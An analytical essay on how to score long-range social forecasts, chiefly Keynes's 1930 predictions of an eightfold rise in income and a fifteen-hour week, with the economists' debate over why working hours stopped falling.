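# Past social-science forecasts of distant societies: Keynes, Kahn, The Limits to Growth and their track record

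## What counts as a forecast of a distant society, and how to score one

Long-range social forecasts predict how people will live several decades or even a century ahead. The best-known ones date from the twentieth century. In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes wrote an essay about the economic life of his generation's grandchildren. Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian-born economist, argued in 1942 that capitalism would give way to socialism. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two American policy analysts, published *The Year 2000* in 1967. In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, based on a computer model of population, industry and resources. In 1973 the sociologist Daniel Bell described a coming "post-industrial" society, in which services and organised knowledge would replace manufacturing at the centre.

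These authors had little in common in politics or mood, but each took a theory or a measured trend, such as compound economic growth, and derived from it how people would live long afterwards. A company that forecasts next year's sales does something similar, but it learns within a year whether it was wrong. Keynes died in 1946, too early to check his forecast for 2030.

The record matters now because writers use the same method to describe societies shaped by artificial intelligence, as the economist Robin Hanson does in his book *The Age of Em*. Nobody can check those descriptions against events yet, but most of the older forecasts have reached their target dates.

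### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and conditional forecasts

A *forecast* is a claim that something will happen by a stated or implied date. Luke Muehlhauser's Open Philanthropy report *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reproduces a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. A *projection* is what follows from a model or trend if its assumptions hold, whether or not its author expects them to. A demographer who calculates that a population growing at 2 per cent a year will double in 35 years has made a projection, even if she expects growth to slow long before then.

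A *scenario* is one coherent description of a possible future, often one of several and usually without a probability. Kahn and Wiener sketched eight of them for *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In one, the world falls into "greater disarray" while Communism is dynamic and democratic morale erodes. A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of what will happen if a stated premise comes true. In the same issue, Donald Schon forecast that numerically controlled knitting machines would come into heavy use in the American clothing industry if the market for knitted goods kept growing at the same rate. Schon called this a projection. Writers of the period used all these words loosely, so a critic has to go by what an author claimed rather than by the label.

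These distinctions determine what a critic can fairly hold against an author. If the premise of a conditional forecast never comes true, events have not tested the forecast. A scenario without a probability cannot fail. Projections are the hardest to score. Kahn and Wiener offered a "surprise-free" projection, in which current trends and expectations continue without major upset, but remarked that a third of a century without many surprises would itself be very surprising. A critic who scored every line of it as a forecast would hold them to claims they had disowned. But they also gave "best estimates" of national output and population in 2000, which a critic can score as forecasts.

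### Scoring a forecast step by step

A scorer fixes the claim and its date, chooses the measure, compares the result with a naive baseline and then checks calibration. Muehlhauser wanted to do this for forecasts that look at least ten years ahead. He listed seven obstacles, four of which each block a different step.

Vague wording leaves it unclear what a forecast claims. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000. This could mean one universal vaccine, wide delivery of several vaccines, or a single vaccine against several germs. Another forecast from the same year was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use sometime between 1971 and 1991. Computer networks reached thousands of people, then millions, then billions, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on how many people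 "wide access" requires. A scorer who settles the meaning after seeing the outcome can make either forecast a hit or a miss. One remedy is for the forecaster to name a judge in advance and forecast that judge's verdict, though this takes a good deal of effort and turns part of the forecast into a guess about the judge.

Choosing the measure means finding data that match the claim and deciding what kind of error to count. Matching data may not exist. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the later statistics that researchers found disagreed with each other, and one of them counted from age 15. The kind of error can matter even more. In 1978 a forecaster expected 55.2 per cent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 to be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 per cent, and an error of about three points is not bad over twelve years. But Mullins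 (2018), in a study that Muehlhauser commissioned, treated every claim as a forecast of *when* something would first happen. Employment had reached 55 per cent in 1985, five years early, so the forecast counted as a failure. The same rule produced an odder result for a 1975 forecast about the antennas of deep-space ground stations in 1985, which counted as wrong by 13 years because the stations had already looked like that in 1972.

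A *naive baseline* is a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", that a forecast must beat to show skill. Without one, a forecaster can score well by predicting only what nobody doubts. In their Daedalus article, Kahn and Wiener put the world's population in 2000 at 6.4 billion and noted that a "naïve" continuation of current tendencies would give 7.2 billion. The actual population was about 6.1 billion, so their forecast was about 0.3 billion too high, while the simple trend was about 1.1 billion too high. That counts in their favour, but forecasters who supply their own baseline can choose one that is easy to beat.

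Most long-range forecasts come with no baseline, as Muehlhauser complains. The ideal baseline would be an extrapolation of the existing trend or a poll of educated people taken at the time. Without either, a scorer can compare forecasters with random guessing if the question has a fixed set of answers. If a country's borders can only stay the same, expand or contract, a random guesser is right one time in three. Few authors who describe whole societies ask questions in that form.

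*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and results: of the claims that a forecaster holds at 90 per cent, about 90 per cent should come true. The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts with probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Take a forecaster with two claims:

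- 90 per cent, and the event happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- 70 per cent, and the event does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Her score is the mean, 0.25. Someone who answers "50 per cent" to every question also scores 0.25, so her forecasts showed no skill on this tiny sample. The score is useful because good calibration alone doesn't require skill. Anyone who gives a 50 per cent chance of heads on each toss of a fair coin will be well calibrated.

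Neither check works unless authors give probabilities, and they seldom did in the long-range exercises that Muehlhauser examined. If half of an author's claims come true, the author was well calibrated if they had given each claim a 50 per cent chance, but overconfident if they had given each 90 per cent. Words like "likely" are too vague to replace numbers. Muehlhauser repeats the story of the 1961 Bay of Pigs landing, which the American military said had a "fair chance". The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against. For most of the famous forecasts of distant societies, then, a scorer can report the size of an error or a *hit rate*, the share of claims that came true on time, but can't measure calibration.

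Muehlhauser's three other obstacles limit what anyone could learn from a score. Forecasters had weak incentives to be accurate, since as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them. Where one method scored better than another, hardly any study had a design that could show why. Past forecasters also had different training and worked on different questions from the people who now want to learn from them. This last obstacle deserves less weight than the others when an author today reasons as Keynes did, inferring a way of life from a growth rate or a theory of behaviour.

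### Iklé's question: what a social prediction is for

Fred Charles Iklé, a social scientist and strategist, raised a more basic doubt in his Daedalus essay "Can Social Predictions Be Evaluated?". He argued that a physicist's prediction succeeds if it comes true, but social predictions serve several purposes, and truth is the right test for only some of them. Some are a guessing game. Others satisfy curiosity about where history is going, and it hardly matters to the reader whether the real future resembles them. He classed nearly all social predictions that reached beyond the year 2000 with futuristic novels. He was interested in "guiding" predictions, which describe the consequences of the different actions people might take.

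Iklé then defined one set of guiding predictions as better than another if the future turns out more to our liking after we follow it than it would have if we had followed the other. He saw that this definition is nearly impossible to apply. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between a Ford and a Chrysler car will never know how he would have fared with the other one, although if he were choosing between shares in the two companies, he could look up both prices. Choices about a whole society are like the choice between cars. Iklé's standard is probably the right one in principle, but critics can't use it to calculate a score. The only question they can settle with evidence is whether the claim came true.

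Iklé's more damaging point for descriptions of distant societies is that they must predict values as well as facts, because they have to forecast what the facts will mean to the people who live with them. A weatherman has trouble only with the facts, since he knows what temperatures people find comfortable. A chemist designing a perfume can predict the boiling point of a new compound but has almost no idea whether anyone will like the smell. People who describe society decades ahead face both difficulties. Nearly every forecaster in 1967 put space travel at the centre of the year 2000, but Iklé suggested that by then the public might be no more interested in a new space mission than people in 1967 were in a new dam in Oklahoma.

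Changing values also alter the facts that forecasters try to predict. Iklé (1971), in *Social Forecasting and the Problem of Changing Values*, gave the example of Hungary, which legalised abortion in 1956. Its birth rate averaged 21 per thousand in the five years before and 15 in the five years after. A demographer in 1950 with perfect data could still have got the birth rate wrong by failing to foresee what legislators would come to accept. Iklé asked whether anybody could have predicted the wider liberalisation of abortion law 15 or 20 years ahead, and called the question "perhaps embarrassing" for his profession.

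Present concerns also shape which topics forecasters choose. Iklé was writing for the American Academy's Commission on the Year 2000, which met in 1965 and 1966. He observed that its list of topics almost matched President Johnson's "Great Society" programme of the year before. He thought the Depression had similarly influenced some twenty years of forecasts. A hit rate does not capture this fault, because it covers only the claims an author made and leaves out subjects the author never thought to raise.

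### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People may respond to a social forecast in ways that bring about the event it describes, making it *self-fulfilling*, or prevent the event, making it *self-defeating*. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from this that accurate economic forecasting was impossible in general. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces his argument to the 1954 replies by Herbert Simon and by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani.

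The replies rest on a simple idea. Suppose that private polling puts a candidate at 55 per cent, and that for every point by which the published figure exceeds 50, a fifth of a point of the vote moves to the underdog. If the pollster publishes 55, the candidate gets 54, and the forecast has spoiled itself. But the pollster can solve for a figure that survives its own publication:

$$p = 55 - 0.2\,(p - 50)$$

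This gives about 54.2. If she publishes 54.2, the candidate gets 54.2. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that such a figure exists whenever the quantities stay within limits and people's reactions vary without sudden jumps.

Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 proof assumes that the forecaster could make a correct forecast if it were kept private. Rochberg's *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (1967), a paper for the RAND Corporation, quotes them admitting that making such a forecast is the main difficulty of social prediction. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) extends their work by showing how to find self-consistent forecasts efficiently, even when people's reactions change abruptly. His method requires many rounds of publishing a forecast, observing the outcome and learning from it, but someone forecasting the next century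 gets only one round. He also proves that a perfectly calibrated forecast of this kind can still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

It is hard to say how large these effects are in practice. Elections are the best-studied case, and the research review Rochberg relied on found some evidence that published polls have small effects on results, but no evidence of a large net effect. Long-range warnings may work differently, since people have decades to respond. For example, writers kept predicting that population would outrun food, and Rochberg thought it reasonable to assume that their predictions spurred research into food production, though he offered equations for this but no data. If harvests then rise, the harvest figures alone cannot show whether the warning was a false alarm or helped prevent a famine. That would take evidence that the people who raised the harvest were responding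 to the warning.

Rochberg also noticed that a warning of the form "If A isn't done, then B will happen" is often shorthand for the much weaker claim that B will become more probable. A scorer has to decide which claim the author meant before scoring the warning.

Self-fulfilling forecasts inflate a forecaster's score. Ikle described planners who present a single forecast of society as inevitable and then permit only the developments that fit it. He was thinking mainly of the Communist states, and cited a Soviet author, A. M. Gendin, who had hinted that the Soviet economic plan worked this way. A planner with that much power can achieve a high hit rate without foresight. Keynes and Kahn had no such power over their readers, so their successes and failures are easier to interpret.

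### Why famous forecasts are a biased sample

Muehlhauser, writing for Open Philanthropy, found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes. Writers who think it feasible list a few forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly. Both draw on forecasts that people remember because they were striking. The bias begins before anyone knows the outcome, because a forecast of modest change is less newsworthy. Bell, introducing the Daedalus issue, complained that the press encouraged spectacular predictions to attract attention. His examples from newspapers of the day included Isaac Asimov's expectation that people would be living underground by 2000.

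People also remember selectively within a single work. In a 1933 novel, H. G. Wells had a European war break out in 1940 after an incident between a Pole and some Nazis in Danzig, which is uncannily close to the events of 1939. Iklé, who quotes the passage, adds that later events did not bear out the rest of the book's ideas. He also recalls an April 1937 poll in which 62 per cent of respondents in the New York area expected another great European war to begin between 1939 and 1945. Hardly anyone remembers that forecast, perhaps because no famous person made it. Iklé chose it because its accuracy astonished him, so it is no more typical than Wells's.

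The works of Keynes, Kahn and the others are valuable because these writers explained their reasoning at length, so a reader can find the step where a derivation went wrong. Measuring how often long-range forecasts succeed requires a larger sample, chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on fame.

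## Keynes in 1930: an eightfold rise in income and a fifteen-hour week

Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) a year into the Great Depression. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021) notes in *The 15-Hour Week* that it began as an after-dinner talk for schoolboys. It still reads like a talk, with round numbers for growth rates and no data on working hours. Keynes wanted to persuade gloomy readers that the slump was temporary and to turn their attention to how people would live in a hundred years.

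### From stagnation to leisure

Keynes began by arguing that the average person in the civilised parts of the world lived about as well in 1700 as in 2000 BC. He thought some periods were perhaps 50 per cent better than others, and at most twice as good. In his view, living standards had barely risen because people made remarkably few important technical inventions and capital did not accumulate.

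Keynes argued that capital began to accumulate in the sixteenth century, after Spanish treasure from the Americas raised prices and profits. To illustrate compound growth, he used the plunder that Francis Drake brought home in 1580. Queen Elizabeth put about £40,000 of it into a trading company, and Keynes calculated that this money, growing at 3¼ per cent a year, would have reached £4 billion by 1930, roughly the value of all Britain's foreign investments. At exactly 3¼ per cent, however, it grows to about £2.9 billion, and reaching £4 billion takes about 3.35 per cent. An extra tenth of a percentage point adds some 40 per cent to the total over 350 years but only about 10 per cent over a century, so Keynes's forecast for 2030 was less sensitive to such errors.

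Keynes calculated that if the world's capital grew by 2 per cent a year, it would multiply seven and a half times in a century (the exact figure is 7.2). Technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 per cent a year even in Europe, where he saw temporary obstacles, and American factories had raised output per head by 40 per cent between 1919 and 1925. He also expected population to grow more slowly than before, so less of the new capital would go on housing and equipping extra people. He therefore predicted that the "standard of life in progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years.

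To multiply by *m* in a century, income has to grow at a yearly rate *g* that satisfies

$$(1+g)^{100} = m$$

A fourfold rise requires *g* to be about 1.4 per cent and an eightfold rise about 2.1 per cent, so this seemingly wide range spans only 0.7 percentage points of annual growth.

Keynes did not explain how he got from his growth rates for capital and efficiency to this range, but a standard textbook formula from the Solow–Swan growth model, which dates from the 1950s, gives an answer inside it. The formula multiplies efficiency by the cube root of capital per head. The cube root reflects a rule of thumb that about a third of income goes to the owners of capital. In a century, efficiency growing at 1 per cent a year rises 2.7 times. If population stays constant, capital growing at 2 per cent a year raises output by a further factor of 1.94, making income 5.2 times as high. According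 to Holt's (2024) summary of his work, *A reappraisal of Keynes's "Economic possibilities for our grandchildren"*, the economist Jörg Bibow sees strong similarities between the Solow–Swan model and Keynes's theory.

To argue that higher incomes would lead to more leisure, Keynes divided human needs into *absolute* needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and *relative* needs, which they feel only because satisfying them puts them above their neighbours. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought people might satisfy their absolute needs sooner than anyone realised, and would then prefer to spend their energy on things other than getting richer.

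This is the weakest step, because Keynes did not estimate what income would satisfy a person's absolute needs or how much of people's spending goes on relative ones. He supposed "for the sake of argument" that everyone would be eight times better off, and concluded that within a century the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, might be solved or at least within sight of solution.

Keynes found this prospect alarming as well as pleasant. Evolution had shaped people to struggle for a living, and he thought most of the idle rich of his day had coped badly without that struggle. He feared a general "nervous breakdown". He expected people to soften the change by sharing the remaining work as widely as possible, in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

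### Four claims with different deadlines

Keynes's essay contains at least four forecasts, not all of them for 2030. Economists usually identify only two, one about growth, which was right, and one about leisure, which was wrong.

Keynes made his income forecast most plainly, writing "I would predict" and giving a date. He was vaguer about the fifteen-hour week, saying only that it "may put off the problem for a great while". He was describing a world that had already solved, or nearly solved, its economic problem. Readers can fairly infer a 2030 deadline for the fifteen-hour week, but Keynes didn't state one.

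Keynes also thought that people might, within his readers' lifetimes, carry out all the operations of agriculture, mining and manufacture with a quarter of the usual human effort. That deadline passed decades ago. Benjamin Friedman's *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015) quotes the phrase as if it covered work in general. The mistake is easy to make because a quarter of the American working week of 1930 was about twelve hours, which is close to fifteen. But Keynes was writing about only three industries, and needing less labour in them doesn't necessarily shorten the working week, since people who leave a farm can work full time in an office.

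Keynes was right about the direction, at least for farming. Friedman reports that farmers and farm labourers fell from about 45 per cent of American workers in 1870 to barely 1 per cent at the time of his writing. In 2025 about 2.1 million Americans were at work in agriculture and 0.5 million in mining, out of nearly 158 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average weekly hours of work and percent of hours teleworked*. These figures do not settle the claim, because part of the fall came before 1930 and a count of workers does not measure the effort that goes into each ton of wheat or coal. Manufacturing would need its own comparison of hours and output.

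The fourth claim is that people would stop admiring the pursuit of money. Loving money as a possession would seem to them "a somewhat disgusting morbidity", and they would be free to drop the customs that reward it. Keynes placed this change after 2030, though many readers include it in his picture of that year. He warned that "for at least another hundred years" people would have to go on treating avarice as a god, because only avarice could lead them out of economic necessity. Nobody can call this claim wrong yet, and it may never be possible to score because Keynes proposed no way to measure the love of money.

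### The income forecast held

The income forecast looked bad at first. American output per head fell by 29 per cent between 1929 and 1933 and did not pass its 1929 level until 1939. This measure divides the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* (2026) by its *Population* (2026) series.

The income forecast did very well over the longer run. Friedman found in 2015 that American output per head was "right on track" to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029. Before the financial crisis of 2007–9, it had been on course to exceed nine times that level.

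Later figures barely change his verdict. By 2025, American output was 20 times its 1929 level and population 2.8 times, so output per head was about 7.1 times as high. The bureau's *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026) shows growth of 1.8 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If that pace lasts, the multiple will be about 7.7 in 2029. Measuring from 1930, the year of the essay, makes the forecast look better, because the slump had already begun. Output per head in 2025 was 7.9 times that of 1930, and will probably pass eight times in 2026.

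Britain has grown more slowly than most rich countries but is also within the range. Crafts puts British output per head in 2011 at 5.15 times its 1931 level. The Office for National Statistics' *Gross domestic product (Average) per head, CVM market prices* shows a further rise of 12 per cent by 2024, and the Office for National Statistics (2026) reports growth of 0.9 per cent for 2025. Combined with Crafts's figure, these put output per head in 2025 at about 5.8 times its 1931 level. Britain won't reach eight times by 2030, since output per head grew by less than 7 per cent in total between 2007 and 2024.

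Holt reports that Bibow found the same four- to eightfold range for industrialised countries in general. Holt calls this growth in gross domestic product, but the figure must be for output per head, because total American output rose twentyfold.

Output per head includes investment and armaments, so it is not quite what Keynes meant by a "standard of life". Consumption per head is closer to his meaning, and Crafts's figures show that in Britain it was 4.7 times as high in 2011 as in 1931. An average can also rise much faster than a typical family's income, and this is central to Friedman's explanation of why hours stopped falling.

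Keynes's own estimate of past growth provides a naive baseline for his forecast. He thought that living standards in Europe and the United States had risen about fourfold in the modern age. If that rise took from 1700 to 1930, the same pace would less than double income by 2030. If it all came after 1800, the same pace would multiply income by about 2.9. Both figures are below the bottom of his range. He predicted during a slump that growth would speed up, and it did, so his forecast was more accurate than an extrapolation of the past growth he described.

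### His two conditions failed

Keynes assumed "no important wars and no important increase in population" when he concluded that the economic problem might be solved within a century. The Second World War began nine years later, and the American population grew from 123 million in 1930 to 342 million in 2025.

Keynes's conditions about war and population were not met, but that can't easily explain why the fifteen-hour week did not follow. Those conditions matter in the essay because they affect how fast a country gets rich. Keynes listed war and population among four things that would govern the pace of progress towards "economic bliss", together with trust in science and the rate at which capital accumulates. Income per head rose on schedule even though the two conditions failed, so it is a weak defence of the fifteen-hour week to say that events never tested his conclusion.

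Keynes seems to have been partly lucky. With actual American population growth, and with capital still growing at 2 per cent a year and efficiency at 1 per cent, the textbook formula gives only about a 3.7-fold rise in income over a century. This is below his range because the same capital has to equip many more people. Efficiency, capital or both must have grown enough faster than the rates he used to offset his error about population.

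### The hours forecast missed

Friedman gives the average American working week as 69 hours in 1830 and 47 hours in 1930. It fell to just under 39 hours by 1970 and has barely changed since. It was 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports 38.3 hours for 2025.

This series probably overstates how much the working week has shortened, which favours Keynes's forecast. Friedman joined three sources, with breaks between 1890 and 1900 and between 1970 and 1980. He describes the figures for 1830 and 1930 as the week of people in full-time work. But the recent figures dipped when involuntary part-time work spread after the financial crisis, so they appear to include part-timers as well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports an average of 38.3 hours for everyone at work and 41.9 hours for people who usually work full time. The full-time week has therefore shortened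 by only about five hours since Keynes wrote.

In Britain hours kept falling for longer, though slowly. Crafts gives annual hours for men, and remarks that Keynes was clearly discussing men's work. British men worked 2,500 hours in 1931, 2,062 in 1981 and 1,840 in 2011. Fifteen hours a week over 52 weeks is 780 hours, so Keynes's forecast required a fall of 69 per cent. By 2011, four-fifths of the way through the forecast period, hours had fallen by 26 per cent. At the 1981 to 2011 pace, they would reach about 1,700 in 2030, more than twice what Keynes expected.

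Some of the British reduction came from longer holidays, which grew from 2.2 weeks a year in 1931 to 5.8 weeks in 2011. In the weeks they worked, men's hours fell from roughly 50 to roughly 40. This was a large change in people's lives, but men still worked far more than the fifteen hours a week Keynes predicted.

### A trend line would have done better

Keynes could have made a forecast simply by extending the past. In the hundred years before 1930 the American week fell from 69 hours to 47. There are two obvious ways to continue that fall for another century. A *linear* trend takes off the same number of hours again:

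$$47 - (69 - 47) = 25$$

A *proportional* trend takes off the same percentage again:

$$47 \times \frac{47}{69} \approx 32$$

A third baseline is no change, which leaves the week at 47 hours. The table compares all three with Keynes's forecast and with the American figures for 2025.

| Forecast for 2030 | Hours a week | Error against all workers (38.3) | Error against full-time workers (41.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
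| Keynes | 15 | 23 too low | 27 too low |
| Linear trend | 25 | 13 too low | 17 too low |
| Proportional trend | 32 | 6 too low | 10 too low |
| No change | 47 | 9 too high | 5 too high |

Keynes's forecast is less accurate than every baseline on both measures. The five years left before 2030 hardly affect this, since the trend lines fall by only about an hour in that time. The most accurate baseline is the proportional trend for all workers and "no change" for full-time workers.

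Friedman is too kind in calling Keynes's prediction "perhaps overly ebullient" but "roughly consistent with the pattern of the prior hundred years". The working week had shortened by 22 hours in a century, and Keynes expected it to shorten by 32 more from a much lower starting point. Proportionally, it would have had to shrink about three times as fast as before.

In 1970 American working hours were still falling along the old linear trend, but they were already well above Keynes's path. The trend gives 38 hours for that year, almost exactly the actual figure, while a straight line from 47 hours down to Keynes's 15 gives 34. Friedman says that Keynes was right on both income and hours until the 1970s, but the halt in the decline that decade accounts for only part of Keynes's error on hours.

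### What the fifteen hours were for

The blog post *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?*, by The Roots of Progress, points out that Keynes chose fifteen hours to satisfy a psychological need. He did not derive the number from a trend or from an estimate of how much work the economy would need. Keynes wrote that everybody would "need to do some work if he is to be contented", and that three hours a day would be enough to satisfy "the old Adam" in most people, meaning their ingrained human nature. Crafts also reads Keynes as saying that people could meet their consumption needs with little or no work, but that most men would not want to give it up completely.

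However, Keynes also wanted people to share out "what work there is still to be done", so he thought some necessary work would remain, though he never estimated how much.

Other writers of the time made similar-sounding forecasts but based them on engineering. The Roots of Progress quotes several from Stuart Chase's 1934 book *The Economy of Abundance*. The electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz foresaw a two-hour working day. The technocrats, a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy, promised a sixteen-hour week and $20,000 a year for every family in North America. Harold Rugg estimated that sixteen to twenty hours of work a week could support a minimum living standard at least ten times that of 1929. Some of these writers may only have meant to show how much industry could produce if managers ran it better. If so, long working hours in 2025 do not prove them wrong.

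That excuse doesn't apply to Keynes, because on the psychological reading he was forecasting what people would want once they were rich, the kind of prediction Iklé thought hardest. His error is then larger than the gap between 15 and 38 hours a week suggests, because he expected people to invent reasons to work as much as 15 hours, and most still work more than twice that for pay.

His forecasts of income and hours were also hard to reconcile with each other. Keynes did not say whether people would be eight times better off before or after they cut their hours. Friedman takes him to have predicted both at once, more consumption and less work. But if income rises eightfold while the week shrinks from 47 hours to 15, then output per hour has to rise about 25 times, provided the same share of people work:

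$$8 \times \frac{47}{15} \approx 25$$

For income to rise eightfold while the working week fell from 47 hours to fifteen, output per hour would have to grow by about 3.3 per cent a year for a century, but Keynes claimed only "more than 1 per cent" for technical efficiency. A fourfold rise, the bottom of his range, would still need about 2.5 per cent. Alternatively, the eightfold figure may describe what people could earn if they kept working 47 hours. In that case, people who took the fifteen-hour week would be only about 2.6 times better off.

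If Americans in 2025 had worked an average of 15 hours a week instead of 38.3, with as many people employed and the same output per hour, output per head would have been about 2.8 times its 1929 level. That is below even the fourfold rise at the low end of Keynes's forecast. US productivity grew enough for him to be right about either income or hours, but not both.

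## Why working hours did not fall to fifteen a week

People took most of their new wealth as goods and services rather than as free time, and economists still disagree about why.

### Two opposite effects of a higher wage

Suppose a woman earns $20 an hour and works 40 hours a week, making $800. If her wage doubles, she can earn the same $800 in 20 hours. Because she is richer, she will probably want more free time as well as more goods, which economists call the *income effect*. But an hour off now costs her $40 in lost pay instead of $20, which gives her a reason to work more, called the *substitution effect*. If the two effects cancel out, she keeps working 40 hours and makes $1,600. If she wants nothing that more money could buy, she cuts her hours to 20.

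For Keynes's forecast to hold, the income effect had to be much larger than the substitution effect. Suppose every doubling of hourly pay cuts hours by the same percentage. If hourly pay rises eightfold, which is three doublings, each doubling has to cut hours by 32 per cent for the week to fall from 47 hours to 15. If Keynes meant that people would be eight times richer even after cutting their hours, hourly pay has to rise about 25 times, and each doubling has to cut hours by 22 per cent. He probably did not expect such a steady response, because in his theory the income effect dominates almost completely once people have met their absolute needs.

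In 2008 Pecchi and Piga published *Revisiting Keynes*, a collection of essays by economists on where his forecast went wrong. In one of them, *Why Do We Work More Than Keynes Expected?*, the labour economist Richard Freeman argued that Keynes had underrated how strongly pay motivates even well-off people to work long hours. His evidence is that Americans on low hourly pay used to work the longest hours, but this reversed in the later twentieth century and the highly paid now do. Time diaries that Crafts used show a similar reversal by education among British men aged 20 to 59. In 1974 highly educated men averaged 320 minutes of paid work a day and the least educated 356. By 2014 the figures were 332 and 318.

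Becker and Rayo (2008), in *Why Keynes underestimated consumption and overestimated leisure for the long run*, another chapter of the book, suggested that Keynes drew the wrong lesson from the English gentlemen of his day, who lived on income from land and shares. In a passage quoted on the economics website Econlib, they point out that such men felt mainly an income effect. Someone whose shares start paying an extra $800 a week is richer, but he gives up no more pay than before when he takes an hour off. Most rich people today owe their wealth to high earnings, so they give up a lot of pay when they take time off. Harford (2015), in *The rewards for working hard are too big for Keynes's vision*, compares a gentleman of 1920s Bloomsbury with an equally wealthy partner in a modern New York law firm, who is "working her socks off".

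This probably explains why Keynes found his forecast plausible, but comparing high and low earners is a poor way to measure the two effects. Freeman himself says that the typical high earner got to the top by working a lot. If so, long hours are partly the cause of high pay. When Keynes wrote, the American working week had been shrinking for a century while wages rose. Unless something else drove that decline, the income effect was the stronger of the two.

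### A slow and steady decline

Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, used data for 25 countries from 1870 to 1998, in which hours worked per person fell by a little under half a per cent a year. They asked what preferences would make hours fall at a constant rate while productivity and consumption grow at constant rates. Their key condition is that the income effect slightly exceeds the substitution effect. In one common version of their model, this means that a doubling of productivity must more than halve the value people place on an extra dollar of spending.

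A single number, ν, measures the excess. If productivity is multiplied by γ each year, then

$$\text{hours are multiplied by } \gamma^{-\nu}, \qquad \text{consumption by } \gamma^{1-\nu}$$

When ν is zero, the two effects cancel and hours do not change. As ν approaches one, people take nearly all the gains as free time. Boppart and Krusell use rough averages of 2 per cent a year for productivity growth and 0.4 per cent for the fall in hours. Solving 1.02^(−ν) = 0.996 gives a ν of about 0.2, so a doubling of productivity cuts hours by 13 per cent. The woman whose wage doubled would work about 35 hours and make about $1,390. Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week required a ν roughly twice as large.

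At 0.4 per cent a year, the American week of 38.3 hours in 2025 would reach fifteen hours after

$$t = \frac{\ln(15/38.3)}{\ln(0.996)} \approx 234 \text{ years}$$

or in about 2259. By then output per hour would have risen about a hundredfold. The date is very sensitive to the rate:

| Yearly fall in hours | Basis in Boppart and Krusell | Fifteen-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Top of their range | about 2212 |
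| 0.4% | Their rough average | about 2259 |
| 0.3% | Bottom of their range | about 2337 |
| 0.2% | American hours per worker, 1970–2015 | about 2476 |

These dates assume that productivity keeps growing at its past rate and that the fall in hours comes from shorter weeks rather than from fewer people working. Boppart and Krusell found that shorter weeks accounted for essentially all of the long-run decline. The evidence for a steady rate is weaker at the start of the period, because the earliest figures are extrapolations for every country except Britain.

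The model is also hard to reconcile with Freeman's hard-working rich, since it implies that a person on a permanently higher wage works less, other things being equal. Boppart and Krusell reply that the evidence is less clear than it looks. They cite a 2014 study by Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante, which found that better-paid people work slightly fewer hours after controlling for age and year. Its estimates imply a ν of 0.184. They add that people who find work less of a strain may also study longer and so earn more, which would hide the effect of the wage itself, but they concede that they have not settled the matter.

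Boppart and Krusell describe Keynes as right about the direction of change in working hours but "wildly off quantitatively", which seems fair. But a slow decline does not explain the postwar United States, which they regard as an exception because hours per person of working age have shown no downward trend there.

### Unequal growth in the United States

Friedman thinks the American exception arose simply because most Americans did not get much richer after the early 1970s. The median family's real income grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3 per cent a year from 1973 to 2012. Over a century, the first rate would multiply income by about sixteen and the second by 1.3. The average working week stopped shrinking at about the time income growth slowed.

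Hourly wages changed even more abruptly. In 2013 dollars, the average for non-supervisory private-sector workers outside farming rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, then slipped to $20.13 by 2013. With a ν of 0.2, the rise should have cut these workers' hours by about 10 per cent, and the later fall should have raised them by about 1 per cent. So Friedman's argument fits well with the model of Boppart and Krusell, who also list stagnant median wages among the possible reasons for the American exception.

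Shrinking families explain only a small part of the slowdown in family income. At the post-1973 growth rate, family income would multiply by 1.3 over a hundred years, or by 1.5 after adjusting for family size. Friedman also considers whether consumption held up better than income, since richer people save more. He cites research from 2012 and 2013 that found consumption inequality had followed income inequality quite closely.

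The argument is weakest for the highest earners. If slow pay growth kept most people at work, those whose pay grew fast should have cut their hours, and they did not. According to Harford, the economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found that American men and women generally gained leisure between 1965 and 2005, but that the best educated and highest earners were exceptions. When a journalist for Government Executive (2016) put this objection to Friedman, he answered that many top earners love their work. That may be so, but he would need this explanation in addition to the one about distribution.

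The best support for Friedman's argument is timing, but that is only one turning point in one country, and even the turning point depends on which figures one uses. In Boppart and Krusell's series for American workers outside farming, the working week kept shrinking by about 0.2 per cent a year from 1970 to 2015. On their account, hours per person held steady because many more people took jobs. If they are right, part of the halt that Friedman set out to explain did not happen.

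### Status, habit, new goods and pleasanter work

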